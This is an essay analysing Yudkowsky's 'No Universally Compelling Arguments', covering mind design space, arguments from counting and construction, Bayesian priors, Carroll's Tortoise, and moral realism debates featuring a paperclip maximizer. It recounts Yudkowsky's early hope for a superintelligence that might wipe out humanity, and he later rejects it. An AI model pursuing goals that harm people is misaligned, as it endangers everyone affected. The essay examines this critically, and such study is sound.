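# Yudkowsky's "No Universally Compelling Arguments" and the space of possible minds

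## What does the post claim, and whom was it answering?

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It was published on 26 June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality. Yudkowsky calls an argument universally compelling if it would in fact persuade every possible mind exposed to it, and he holds that no argument would, however convincing it seems to us. The thesis covers arguments about matters of fact as well as moral ones. He used it in particular to answer people who hoped that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the true morality by itself and then follow it.

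The post belongs to the Sequences, a long series of essays Yudkowsky wrote for the blog in those years. It is second, after an introductory post, in the LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence*, a list of 38 posts on what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. The later ebook of the Sequences, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, uses a different order. The post is essay 266 in the ebook, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Mere Goodness*, and it follows up essay 263, which was posted the day before. Two other essays come between them.

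Yudkowsky begins by asking why the thesis should frighten anyone. Some people feel no alarm, he thinks, because they never had strong intuitions about standards beyond personal taste. Others feel that if some people could never be persuaded that the sky is blue, "the sky is blue" would be just an arbitrary opinion. He answers that validity and objectivity must rest on something other than universal persuasion. The same worry arises about ethics for anyone drawn to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. (The essay series *Moral Anti-Realism* defines the opposing view as denying that there are objective moral values or normative facts.) Yudkowsky's thesis does not, on its face, contradict moral realism, because it is about persuasion rather than truth.

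### The map of mind design space

The day before, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky had replied to people who asked him what artificial intelligences will be like. He called this a trick question because it treats AIs as a natural class. Humans are one, since they share a brain architecture, but he compared "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Living things on Earth have parts in common, such as ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Any two AI designs, he argued, might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

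He then drew mind design space, the set of all possible minds, as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because the members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. The dot lies inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people as we understand people. That ellipse lies inside the volume of posthuman minds, everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere holds minds in general, including possible AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimization processes. Yudkowsky explained that term a few months later, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, as a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Natural selection belongs in this larger space, outside the sphere, because it designs complex working machinery without being a mind.

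Yudkowsky took the map as a reason to avoid claiming that all minds do something, or that no minds do it. He supported this with a counting argument about minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits. In his account, people make such claims because they put themselves in the other mind's place, ask what they would do, and get an answer that holds for humans. Or they imagine a mind doing something strange, think of reasons they would never do it, and conclude that no such mind could exist. One can always reply that anything that behaves so stupidly is by definition not a mind, and Yudkowsky remarks that he had seen people try that too.

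The map has no axes and no scale, and the post doesn't define a mind. One commenter asked what Yudkowsky meant by "mind", and another asked whether a later post would give a reason to believe in the space. Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought that ATP synthase was no evidence for it, because it is a building block and very different things can be made of the same blocks. Goetz wrote that, by the same reasoning, the word "the" would show that *Hamlet* is closer to an English restaurant menu than two works of literature from different countries are to each other.

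Yampolskiy (2014) later made the idea more exact in *The Universe of Minds*, which treats a mind as a program that would exhibit intelligence if run on a suitable system. Every program is a string of binary digits, so each mind corresponds to a whole number, and the set of minds is countable. The set is also infinite, because a mind whose favourite number is N can be copied with the favourite number changed to N+1, and this can be repeated without end. On this view, the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are a small finite subset of an infinite set. But the minds in this proof differ only in their favourite number, so it shows little about how varied minds can be.

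The idea of a space of possible minds is older than either author's use of it. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984, and wanted the idea for a research programme. In the passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman urges researchers to stop looking for one major boundary between things with minds and things without, and instead to compare many systems in detail, from thermostats and bacteria to infants, chimpanzees and computers. He expected the space to have many divisions, rather than being a smooth continuum or splitting simply in two. In Yampolskiy's summary, the work had two levels, first a survey of what different minds can do, and then an inquiry into how different virtual machines (roughly, the software organisation of a system) might explain those abilities. Decades later, in *An Alternative to Working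 on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman was still urging researchers to look beyond adult humans. Yudkowsky's post does not mention Sloman and has a different purpose. Yudkowsky mainly needed the space to be big, whereas Sloman hoped that people would chart its structure.

### The two hopes

Towards the end of the 26 June post, Yudkowsky turns to the people he is arguing with. All of them had views on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe and beneficial because of its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. Yudkowsky had already criticised the idea that programmers need to put in only one great moral principle. He thought it an even worse mistake to suppose that they need not put it in at all because any AI will inevitably reach it. He attributes this hope to Marc Geddes and to the novelist John C. Wright, who spent tens of pages of the third *Golden Age* book on a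 universal morality that must persuade any AI. Yudkowsky thinks the idea appeals to people because they dream of commands that no sufficiently advanced mind can disobey.

People who hold the other hope are humbler and do not claim to know the true morality. They want an AI "created perfectly free", without constraints imposed by flawed humans who desire slaves, so that it can arrive at virtue on its own, perhaps at virtues its makers never imagined. Yudkowsky thinks better of this motive but says that the plan rests on a flawed understanding of freedom and will not work. As examples he gives John K. Clark, Richard Hollerith (with a question mark) and "Eliezer1996", meaning himself twelve years earlier.

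Yudkowsky set out the view in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message he sent to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, on 3 December 1996. He argued that the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would be ethical. Most goals, he wrote, are subgoals. You cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends in goals that evolution or upbringing put there, and these have no justification at all. The "Meaning of Life" would be a goal that justifies itself, much as a First Cause needs no earlier cause, so Yudkowsky expected it to be the same for every observer. He argued that any being that questions all its goals will form the concept, and that if it cannot yet say what the Meaning is, it will adopt the interim goal of finding out. The Power will therefore be ethical, provided that such a goal can "override built-in goals". He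 also advised leaving out anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, since they might backfire badly.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several autobiographical posts from September 2008. Suppose life has meaning with probability p, and every outcome has zero utility if it has none. The expected utility of any act is then p times its utility if life has meaning. Since p is the same for every act, one may always choose as if life has meaning. Humans have failed to discover what the meaning is, so they should build something smart enough to find it. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity must be saying either that this would be right, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong.

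Looking back, Yudkowsky finds more flaws in this than he can count. The one relevant to the June post is that he assumed, without noticing, that any mind which derived a "should" would be bound by it. He thought of "should" as an abstract essence of compellingness, and so equated what would compel an arbitrary mind with what humans mean by "right". He also warns that he does not trust his memory of the period and cannot bear to reread his old writing, so the 1996 message is better evidence of what he thought then. It confirms his account on the main point and contains an early form of the 1997 argument. In it he writes that if human lives have no objective meaning then, ethically speaking, he doesn't care if the Powers grind people up for spare atoms.

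Yudkowsky gave up this view slowly. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he dates his first doubt to 2000, when he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Such people would have a reason to back a rival project, which conflicted with his belief that nobody could have a justified conflict of interest over superintelligence. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, might be one of them. Yudkowsky responded by trying to devise a fallback morality in case superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic. To do so, he had to ask for the first time how to write a morality into a machine without relying on an essence of rightness.

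The final break came some time after 2002 (Yudkowsky is unsure of the year), while he was working on a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that narrowed down which futures could happen, without any thought behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and arrived at the general idea of an optimization process. He could then picture an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes, together with a utility function that ranks the outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls realizing that an AI could be given any utility function, and that with a different one it would steer the future somewhere else. He also saw that his own 1997 design, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have wiped out the human species and turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and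 stored energy with no use.

### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thinks people who hold either hope are imagining a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness in the mind that could inspect the mind's own code and overrule it. He had described the mistake earlier that June in *Ghosts in the Machine*. People think of programming an AI as giving instructions to someone inside it, who reads them and decides whether to go along. His examples come from beginners' programming classes. One student's program printed a total before calculating it, so it always printed zero. The student protested that the right solution was logical and that the computer should have put the instructions in the right order.

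A computer has no separate mind inside it that could reject its code. If an AI rejects part of its code, that decision results from the code it started with and how that code has since processed its input. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine can do better than its makers. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, found moves that its programmers could not have found, but it did so by running the code they had written.

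In the 26 June post he applies this to arguments. Universally compelling arguments might exist if there were a ghost with a core that any valid argument must convince. A programmer could then give the ghost mistaken code, and the ghost would override it after hearing the argument or discovering it alone. He answers, "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI". A programmer may well design an AI to review its own source code and hand it back if something looks wrong, but the programmer also made the part that does the reviewing, and that part judges by whatever standards it has.

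In the comments on the post, a self-described moral realist at heart raised the second hope again, that people could give an AI plenty of knowledge about what humans think is right and wrong and let it figure out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running while the AI made that judgment, and where the code would have come from. The commenter replied that some code would of course be running, and that it would trace back to a programmer at a keyboard, but not in a way a human could follow. The commenter argued that if people already knew which code it was, the AI would not be smarter than they are.

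Besides the counting argument from the day before, Yudkowsky argues that for any physical system that accepts an argument, one could build another that hears the same argument and does not accept it. Whether an argument compels therefore depends on the mind that processes it. He sees the same pattern in probability theory, where two reasoners can correctly apply Bayes's rule to the same evidence and reach different conclusions because they began with different priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing the evidence. After both watch four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel, one may put the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7.

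Yudkowsky says many philosophers take this to show that Bayesian reasoning is arbitrary. He thinks they are wishing for a listener who starts with no assumptions but whom a good argument would still convince. This listener is the ghost again. He argues that a mind stripped of every assumption would be something more like a rock, which no argument can persuade, than a perfectly open-minded philosopher. He allows that some arguments might compel any neurologically intact human, but humans occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

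## Do the post's arguments work?

Yudkowsky gives two direct arguments for his thesis. The first is based on the number of possible minds, and the second describes how to build a mind that disagrees. The counting argument fails as a proof. The construction argument works if the thing built really is a mind, and the more serious objections are about whether it is.

### Counting minds

There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 ways to fill in a trillion bits. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky treats each one as a separate chance for "all minds do X" to be false and for "at least one mind does X" to be true. The next day he applied this to persuasion. With so many chances, it seems that for any given argument, at least one mind must remain unpersuaded.

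The post's counting argument would be sound if minds were independent trials, each with some chance of rejecting a given argument. Suppose each of N minds independently rejects the argument with probability p. The chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N is as large as it is in the post, this is practically 1 even if p is one in a billion billion. But if p is exactly 0, the result is 0 however large N is. Anyone who believes that an argument is universally compelling believes that p is 0 for that argument, so the counting assumes what is in dispute. It also assumes independence. If something about being a mind forces a mind to accept the argument, then all N minds accept it for the same reason.

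A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* noted that the same argument could be made against the statement that every number from one to a trillion is positive, which has a trillion chances to be false but is true. Similarly, nearly all prime numbers are odd, but this is no reason to doubt that 2 is even. Even if most generalizations about minds are false, someone with a specific reason to believe one of them would not have to give it up.

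The figure for N is also doubtful, because it counts bit strings, not minds. Another commenter gave the example of systems built from Boolean symbolic logic, a very large space where leading AI researchers once expected to find minds but which the commenter believed contains none.

The counting argument does not refute itself, because its conclusion that "generalizations about all minds are probably false" is a statement about generalizations, not a generalization about all minds.

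Yudkowsky was fairly careful about how much he claimed. He wrote only that the numbers "would seem to argue" for his conclusion, and he had said the day before that almost any *logically consistent* property one could imagine belongs to some possible mind. Counting can't show that a property is consistent with being a mind. He later returned to the argument in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on whether an AI of any level of intelligence could have any goal. There he calls the argument exceptionally generic, because it applies equally to any property of a mind, but "still weighty even so". He values it mainly for breaking the habit of thinking of an AI as a strange new kind of person.

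The article also raises the worry that the argument proves too much, since one could use it to show that some minds think 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds might be weak, have other defects, or be unlikely ever to exist. This is a problem for anyone who infers from the size of the space of possible minds that minds with odd goals would be capable, but not for the 2008 thesis, since Yudkowsky already accepts that some possible minds reject sound arithmetic. The counting argument does support placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that all minds do something, and failing to think of an exception is not enough to meet it.

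### Building a mind that disagrees

The construction argument does not depend on probabilities. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments*, reprints a summary of the post from the LessWrong wiki that gives only this argument, without the counting.

Yudkowsky assumes that every thought happens in some physical system. In his example, a certain transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts at time T, which signals that the mind has just accepted an argument. One could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor. At time T, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which signals that the mind does not accept the argument. This breaks no laws of physics, because the builders put the grey man there. For the argument to persuade this system too, Yudkowsky says, a little blue woman would have to appear out of nowhere and strangle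 the grey man.

One commenter asked how the two figures differed, and what would happen if there were a legitimate cause for the blue woman to come out every time. Engineers could build a system that contains her, and it would accept the argument because they built it that way. But they could also build a system without her, and a universally compelling argument would require her to appear in every system, including that one.

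The same idea works without the little people. For any mind A that accepts the argument, we can describe a mind B that runs a complete copy of A and gives the opposite verdict, so B rejects the argument. If no mind accepts the argument, it isn't universally compelling either. B needs only slightly more code than A, so if A is physically possible, there is little reason to think B isn't.

This proves that for every argument there is some mind that rejects it. It does not prove the much stronger claim that a single mind rejects every argument. (Similarly, every person has a mother, but nobody is the mother of everyone.) B accepts whatever A rejects. The difference matters because people sometimes object that something no argument could move would not be thinking at all. They may be right, but the post's conclusion requires only that each argument fail with some mind, even if every mind accepts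 many arguments.

The negating mind B reverses all of A's verdicts and would probably be useless at most tasks, whereas the grey man reverses a single verdict and leaves the rest of the mind unchanged. But he acts at the last step, after the mind has apparently finished reasoning, so one could say that the mind was persuaded and he only stopped it from showing this. A better example would be a mind whose disagreement comes from its own reasoning.

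### Two reasoners and a barrel

Yudkowsky's example of the barrel of red and white balls comes closer to this. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen r red balls in n draws puts the chance that the next ball is red at (r + 1)/(n + 2). After four red balls and one white, that is 5/7. The rule follows from a prior on which every proportion of red balls in the barrel is equally likely.

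Yudkowsky does not name the prior of the reasoner who answers 2/7, but a Beta(2, 14) prior would give that answer. Statisticians often use Beta(a, b) priors, where the reasoner predicts as if they had already counted a red balls and b white ones. After r reds in n draws, the chance of red on the next draw is (a + r)/(a + b + n). Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. With Beta(2, 14), the same five draws give (2 + 4)/(2 + 14 + 5) = 6/21 = 2/7. Both reasoners apply Bayes's rule correctly.

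These two would come close to agreeing as they saw more draws. Before the first draw, they put the chance of red at 1/2 and 1/8, and both raised it after the five draws. After 400 red balls and 100 white ones in total, their answers would be about 0.80 and 0.78. So this version of the example shows that reasonable people can differ when they have little evidence, which hardly anyone denies.

Other priors never converge on the observed frequency. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Priors as Mathematical Objects* wrote code for an "anti-Laplace" rule, which subtracts the answer given by Laplace's rule from 1. After four red balls and one white, it also gives a 2/7 probability that the next ball is red. After 400 red and 100 white, it gives about 0.20, because a reasoner who follows it expects red less the more often red comes up.

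The anti-Laplace reasoner also obeys Bayes's rule. Yudkowsky explains in the post how to turn a rule for predicting the next ball into a prior by multiplying the rule's predictions. With Laplace's rule, for instance, the sequence red, white, white, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/30. The same method gives the anti-Laplace reasoner a probability for every sequence, and updating that prior on the balls drawn reproduces the anti-Laplace rule's predictions exactly.

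A prior in this sense therefore determines both the opening guess and how evidence changes it. Suppose three people each think there is a 50% chance that the first ball from an urn of ten will be red, and it is red. The first believes that the urn held exactly five balls of each colour, and now puts the chance that the next is red at 4/9. The second uses Laplace's rule and says 2/3. The third began by treating every sequence of colours as equally likely, and will keep saying 1/2 whatever comes out of the urn. Yudkowsky comments that Bayesian updating guarantees a kind of consistency but not correctness.

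The point applies to machines that learn from data. *Inductive Bias*, the post before that one, gives the example of an algorithm that sees one white swan and predicts that the next will be white. The prediction does not follow logically from what it has seen, but it would if one added the assumption that all swans are the same colour. Every learner needs some assumption of this kind, and learners with different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same observation.

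### The Tortoise and the rock

*A Priori* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses Occam's razor to discuss whether a reasoner could do without such assumptions and rely on arguments alone. The razor is the principle that the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well is more likely to be true. Its past success is not enough to justify it, because the hypothesis that it works until 8 October 2007 (the date of *A Priori*) and then stops fits the record just as well. The only objection to that hypothesis is that it is more complicated, which is an appeal to the razor. Yudkowsky concedes that there may be no way to persuade a judge who does not already accept the principle.

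The trouble goes deeper than Occam's razor, because even a valid deduction needs something besides its premises. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, takes a simple piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

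The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still does not accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. Achilles protests that logic would now take him "by the throat", and the Tortoise asks Achilles to write this down as another premise. Months later Achilles is still writing, and his notebook has more than a thousand steps.

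Yudkowsky took up the dialogue in *Created Already In Motion*, five days after the post on universally compelling arguments. The Tortoise has every premise he needs but lacks the process that would take him from them to the conclusion. When a reasoning mind believes X and "if X then Y", those beliefs cause it to believe Y as well. Yudkowsky calls this a dynamic, meaning something that happens in a mind rather than a sentence stored there. A rock has no dynamics, and no argument can give it any. He therefore likens a mind without assumptions to a rock, since even an impartial philosopher would need some way of weighing arguments.

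The commenter Ari objected that the regress starts again with dynamics, because the mind would need a second dynamic telling it to run the first, and then a third. Yudkowsky replied that "dynamics don't say things; they do things". This seems right. The regress arises because Achilles keeps giving the Tortoise more sentences to accept, and the Tortoise can accept each one without inferring anything from it. A mind that simply makes the inference doesn't need another sentence telling it to.

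Yudkowsky extends the point from belief to action with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind may believe that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it will do nothing unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the system that controls its actions. Telling the mind that acting on such labels is fuzzle does not help, because that only adds another belief. A proof that minds with the dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it does not help either, unless the mind is already disposed to rewrite itself to become more fuzzle.

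People don't reliably make even simple inferences. One commenter had known the word "aqueduct" and that *aqua* is Latin for water without noticing that the English word comes from the Latin one.

This doesn't explain how a mind could know that it started in the right place. A commenter on the same post raised this as the standard problem with dogmatism, since everyone has to start somewhere but not every starting point is good. Yudkowsky answers in *A Priori* that evolution built brains without using arguments, and that brains can still produce accurate beliefs. That explains how a mind could be right without having justified itself to a listener who assumes nothing. But any check on a brain's accuracy has to use a brain, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted an outside check, though an argument's failure to persuade a rock is still no evidence that the argument is bad.

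### What counts as a mind

The rock is not a mind, and some readers thought Yudkowsky's other dissenters weren't minds either. One commenter in 2008 imagined an uploaded copy of himself connected to a small speech-recognition device. Whenever the device hears someone ask "is the sky blue", it resets the upload to the state it was once in after hearing "is the sky green". The combined system can't be persuaded in the normal way, but the commenter would call only the upload a mind and consider the device external to it. Phil Goetz, agreeing with Mike Vassar, complained that Yudkowsky was using "mind" to mean something like any computable function, when it ought to mean a program that controls an agent pursuing goals in the real world. Goetz thought this definition would considerably narrow the range of possible minds. He suggested that if the minds must also look after themselves and compete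 for resources, sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than human minds do.

A reader had raised a version of this objection the year before, in a comment on *A Priori*, suggesting that any conceivable entity that knew enough would conclude that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky replied that this only built the desired conclusion into the meanings of "entity" and "knows enough", and that he could always build a tape recorder that plays "Two and two make five!" forever. The same reply appears on Arbital, applied to intelligence. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and can build Dyson spheres, structures that capture the energy of a star. Defining "intelligent" to exclude this AI would not change its behaviour or its power.

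This reply is decisive against someone who merely redefines a word. It is weaker against Goetz, who gave a reason for the narrower definition. A tape recorder that repeats a falsehood is no threat to anyone, and a theory of minds loses little by leaving it out. If the question is about agents that can get things done, it is fair to ask what such agents must have in common, and pointing to tape recorders doesn't answer that question.

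The construction argument can survive a narrower definition, though in a more limited form. The anti-Laplace reasoner needs no reset device, because it disagrees in all its ordinary reasoning. But reasoning that way about everything would make it hopeless at getting what it wants, so Goetz could exclude it. An agent that differs on a single verdict is much harder to exclude. It could reject one argument about ancient history and still build bridges and win at chess, although refusing to accept that fire burns would soon get it into trouble. Under Goetz's definition, then, whether a dissenting mind is possible depends on how much the agent loses by rejecting the argument.

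## Does the argument count against moral realism?

A moral realist can agree that every argument fails to persuade some possible mind. In 2008 one commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* was puzzled that Yudkowsky thought anyone believed otherwise, since we meet irrational minds every day. The commenter thought the position worth criticising was that some arguments would compel "any sufficiently rational mind". Another commenter replied that few people would say outright that their arguments should convince everyone, but that most people argue as though this were true.

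Even the people Yudkowsky named expected obedience only from sufficiently advanced minds. So the serious question is what a mind must accept if nothing is wrong with it.

### Persuasion and commitment

An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. It persuades a mind when it leads that mind to believe the conclusion. It rationally commits a mind when the mind's own beliefs, or the fact that it is an agent, require it to accept the conclusion, whether or not it does. Like Carroll's Tortoise, someone who believes that all mammals breathe air and that whales are mammals, but denies that whales breathe air, is committed to a conclusion they don't believe.

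Yudkowsky's constructions all concern persuasion. The little grey man stops a mind from assenting to an argument, but he does not make the argument unsound or change what follows from the mind's other beliefs. The constructions therefore do not count against a realist who holds only that some moral claims are true.

A more ambitious view is that morality rationally commits every agent. Immanuel Kant held something like this, and one commenter took him to be Yudkowsky's real opponent. Yudkowsky's construction partly applies to this view. If an argument commits a mind because of certain beliefs, one can describe another mind that lacks those beliefs and so is not committed by the argument. A commitment that binds every agent must therefore come from something no agent can lack, and Kantians look for it in agency itself.

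Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, asks what justifies morality's claims on us. She thinks a history of our moral practices could not answer this, because people who believed the history might stop being moral. Few would make a great sacrifice for rules they thought politicians had invented to control them. One of the four modern answers she lists is realism, which holds that moral claims describe facts that are normative in themselves. She prefers the Kantian answer, which finds the source of obligation in the agent's own will. Her view is therefore a rival to realism as she defines it, though she also wants a morality that binds people whatever they desire.

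Her argument starts from our ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, we need reasons, and we get them from how we conceive of ourselves. Without such a conception, we would have no reasons and could not act. She holds that our humanity is the source of these reasons. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, she concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all". From this she infers that human beings are valuable.

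The last step needs further support, because a being could value its own power to choose and nobody else's. The argument also applies only to beings that ask whether an impulse gives them a reason. A machine might work out which action would produce the most paperclips and perform it without ever considering that question.

David Enoch's objection in "Agency, Shmagency" is more general. He imagines a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible but lacking whatever is supposed to be essential to agency. It can grant everything Korsgaard claims about agents and then ask why it should be one. Similarly, someone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess, but telling them so gives them no reason to play chess instead of another game with the same pieces.

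Matthew Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a citizen can have duties as a citizen without having had any reason to become one. But the reply only helps the Kantian with beings that are agents in the required sense. A shmagent might still be very good at achieving its goals, and the argument would not commit it to anything.

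### Physics and paperclips

Chris Hallquist wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) partly in response to a report that someone had cited Yudkowsky's thesis as a decisive refutation of moral realism. He pointed out that the thesis also applies to mathematics and science. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule of inference that Carroll's Tortoise would not apply. Others, like the anti-Laplace reasoner, think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again, and they defend this way of reasoning by saying that it has never worked before.

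Hallquist admits that such minds would be unlikely to evolve or to survive for long. But he finds it easy to imagine a mind that gets along well in the world and is hopeless on one question, such as a young-earth creationist whom no evidence would ever persuade. The possibility of such a person is no reason to doubt that there is an objective truth about the age of the Earth, so the lack of a universally persuasive moral argument is no reason to doubt that there is one about morality.

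This disposes of the supposed refutation. It does not show that morality is objective, since astrology has no universally persuasive arguments either.

The top comment on Hallquist's post said that people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. In the first, no argument in any field is universally compelling, because none could convince a rock or a mind that rejects modus ponens. In the second, an argument only has to convince minds that are sufficiently sane and intelligent. Such minds would all eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as approximations, but a sane and intelligent paperclip maximizer need not come to value life, beauty or justice. The commenter thought that people troubled by Yudkowsky's thesis have the second sense in mind.

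One commenter objected that "sufficiently sane" just means "accepts the arguments we accept". Another defined it as having a strong enough tendency to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. This definition does not mention modus ponens, so we have to find out whether sane minds use it. But the definition helps the realist, because if there are moral truths and the paperclip maximizer fails to reach them, the maximizer would seem to be less than fully sane, as a third commenter suggested.

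The answer was that Clippy, the usual nickname for the paperclip maximizer, "knows what is moral and what isn't. He just doesn't care." A realist should welcome this answer, because if Clippy knows what is moral, it has converged with us on the moral facts, as it has on physics, and differs from us only in what it wants. The top comment had compared believing a physical theory with valuing justice, but a sane mind might also value physics only as a means to something else.

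It is less clear whether Clippy knows what is moral. Another commenter argued that it does, on the grounds that morality is a matter of human values and human approval, and Clippy can predict people accurately. But an atheist may be able to predict everything a theologian will say about angels without knowing anything about angels, because there is nothing to know. A realist who expects minds to converge on morality needs Clippy to believe that cruelty is wrong, not just to predict that people will say so.

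Physics does have an advantage over ethics here. Clippy's factories may fall down if it is wrong about gravity, but having no views about cruelty need not make any of its predictions about paperclips fail. The realist can reply that some mathematics is like this too, since an engineer can build bridges for a lifetime without considering whether there are infinitely many primes. But the engineer could follow a short proof that there are, and realists have to explain what would take the place of such a proof in ethics. That is an old problem for moral realism, and it would remain even if every possible mind happened to agree with us.

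### Correct heaps and correct nests

Some readers have taken Yudkowsky for a relativist, who thinks that no morality is more correct than any other. He had already answered this reading with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, which he published on 10 August 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. It describes a species that cares most about making correct heaps of pebbles, although its members cannot explain what makes a heap correct. A great leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, but over the following centuries the most educated people came to think it wasn't, and they scattered all such heaps. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

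The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. Yudkowsky never states this rule, and at least one reader missed it until someone mentioned it in the comments. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's two heaps showed that 1,957 is 19 × 103.

The pebble sorters are about to build artificial intelligence. A minority, the Heap Relativists, warn that the machines might make heaps of 8. They also say that such machines would be no more right or wrong than anyone else, and some cynical philosophers deny that there has ever been any progress in sorting pebbles. The majority find the warning absurd, because they think any superintelligence would see at a glance that 8 is incorrect. The relativists are right that the machines might make heaps of 8, but wrong that no one's heaps are more correct than anyone else's. Biko was wrong about 91, for example, and later generations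 got it right. The majority know that there are such facts, but they assume that any mind clever enough to see them would care about them. One commenter observed that a superintelligence would easily work out that the sorters were talking about primes. That is true, but it might still not want to build heaps with a prime number of pebbles.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, where a species of birds feels that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. In *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, the birds continue their conversation, and one worries that their nests might be arbitrary. The other replies that "Thirteen is correct, nine is incorrect" is a true answer to a question that birds are born to ask. Aliens with other aims don't disagree with the birds about thirteen, because they aren't asking that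 question. She compares this to humour, since meeting an alien with no sense of humour would not prove that no jokes are funny. The alien could even learn to predict which jokes the birds will find funny without enjoying any of them.

If moral claims are like this, some of them are true whatever anyone thinks, just as thirteen would still be prime if every bird changed its mind about nests. This satisfies a modest definition of moral realism. But the birds' nature determines what question they are asking when they call a nest correct, and the second bird denies that there is any cosmic standard outside them. Many realists want a standard that applies to the aliens as well.

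Yudkowsky also denies that Clippy's behaviour is evidence for relativism. He explains on Arbital that Clippy only calculates which actions lead to more paperclips. It does not weigh paperclips against human life and find the paperclips better justified. Watching it could teach us a lot about how to make paperclips, but not that making them is as good an aim as any other.

### Can Clippy disagree with us?

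The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's account leaves no room for moral disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's claim is true whenever his own morality prohibits abortion, and his morality does prohibit it, then Sally has nothing to dispute. Yet she plainly disagrees with him. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analysing morality.

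Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob can be wrong about what his own morality implies. Yudkowsky thinks of a person's morality as something like a computation, and a short program can produce output that nobody could guess from reading it. One Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with six states and two symbols writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops. Bob might be mistaken about what a fetus can perceive, or confused about consciousness and so about what a person is. His upbringing might also be influencing his judgment in ways he would reject if he noticed them.

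Yudkowsky says that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. Bob and Sally each expect that most humans, given the same facts and arguments, would come to agree with them. If so, they are answering the same question and one of them is wrong. If their moralities turn out to differ fundamentally, they were wrong to think they disagreed. Yudkowsky accepts that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do different things without disagreeing, but he advises against saying this of other humans. He argues that even a psychopath shares our moral framework if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that cured the condition.

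Several commenters thought this made human agreement look too easy. One replied that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares about other people. Yudkowsky answered that he was imagining an ability to care that was damaged rather than missing, and that he would want to stay close to the rest of humanity. Another commenter asked whether he would also take a pill to make him care less if he turned out to care more than most people.

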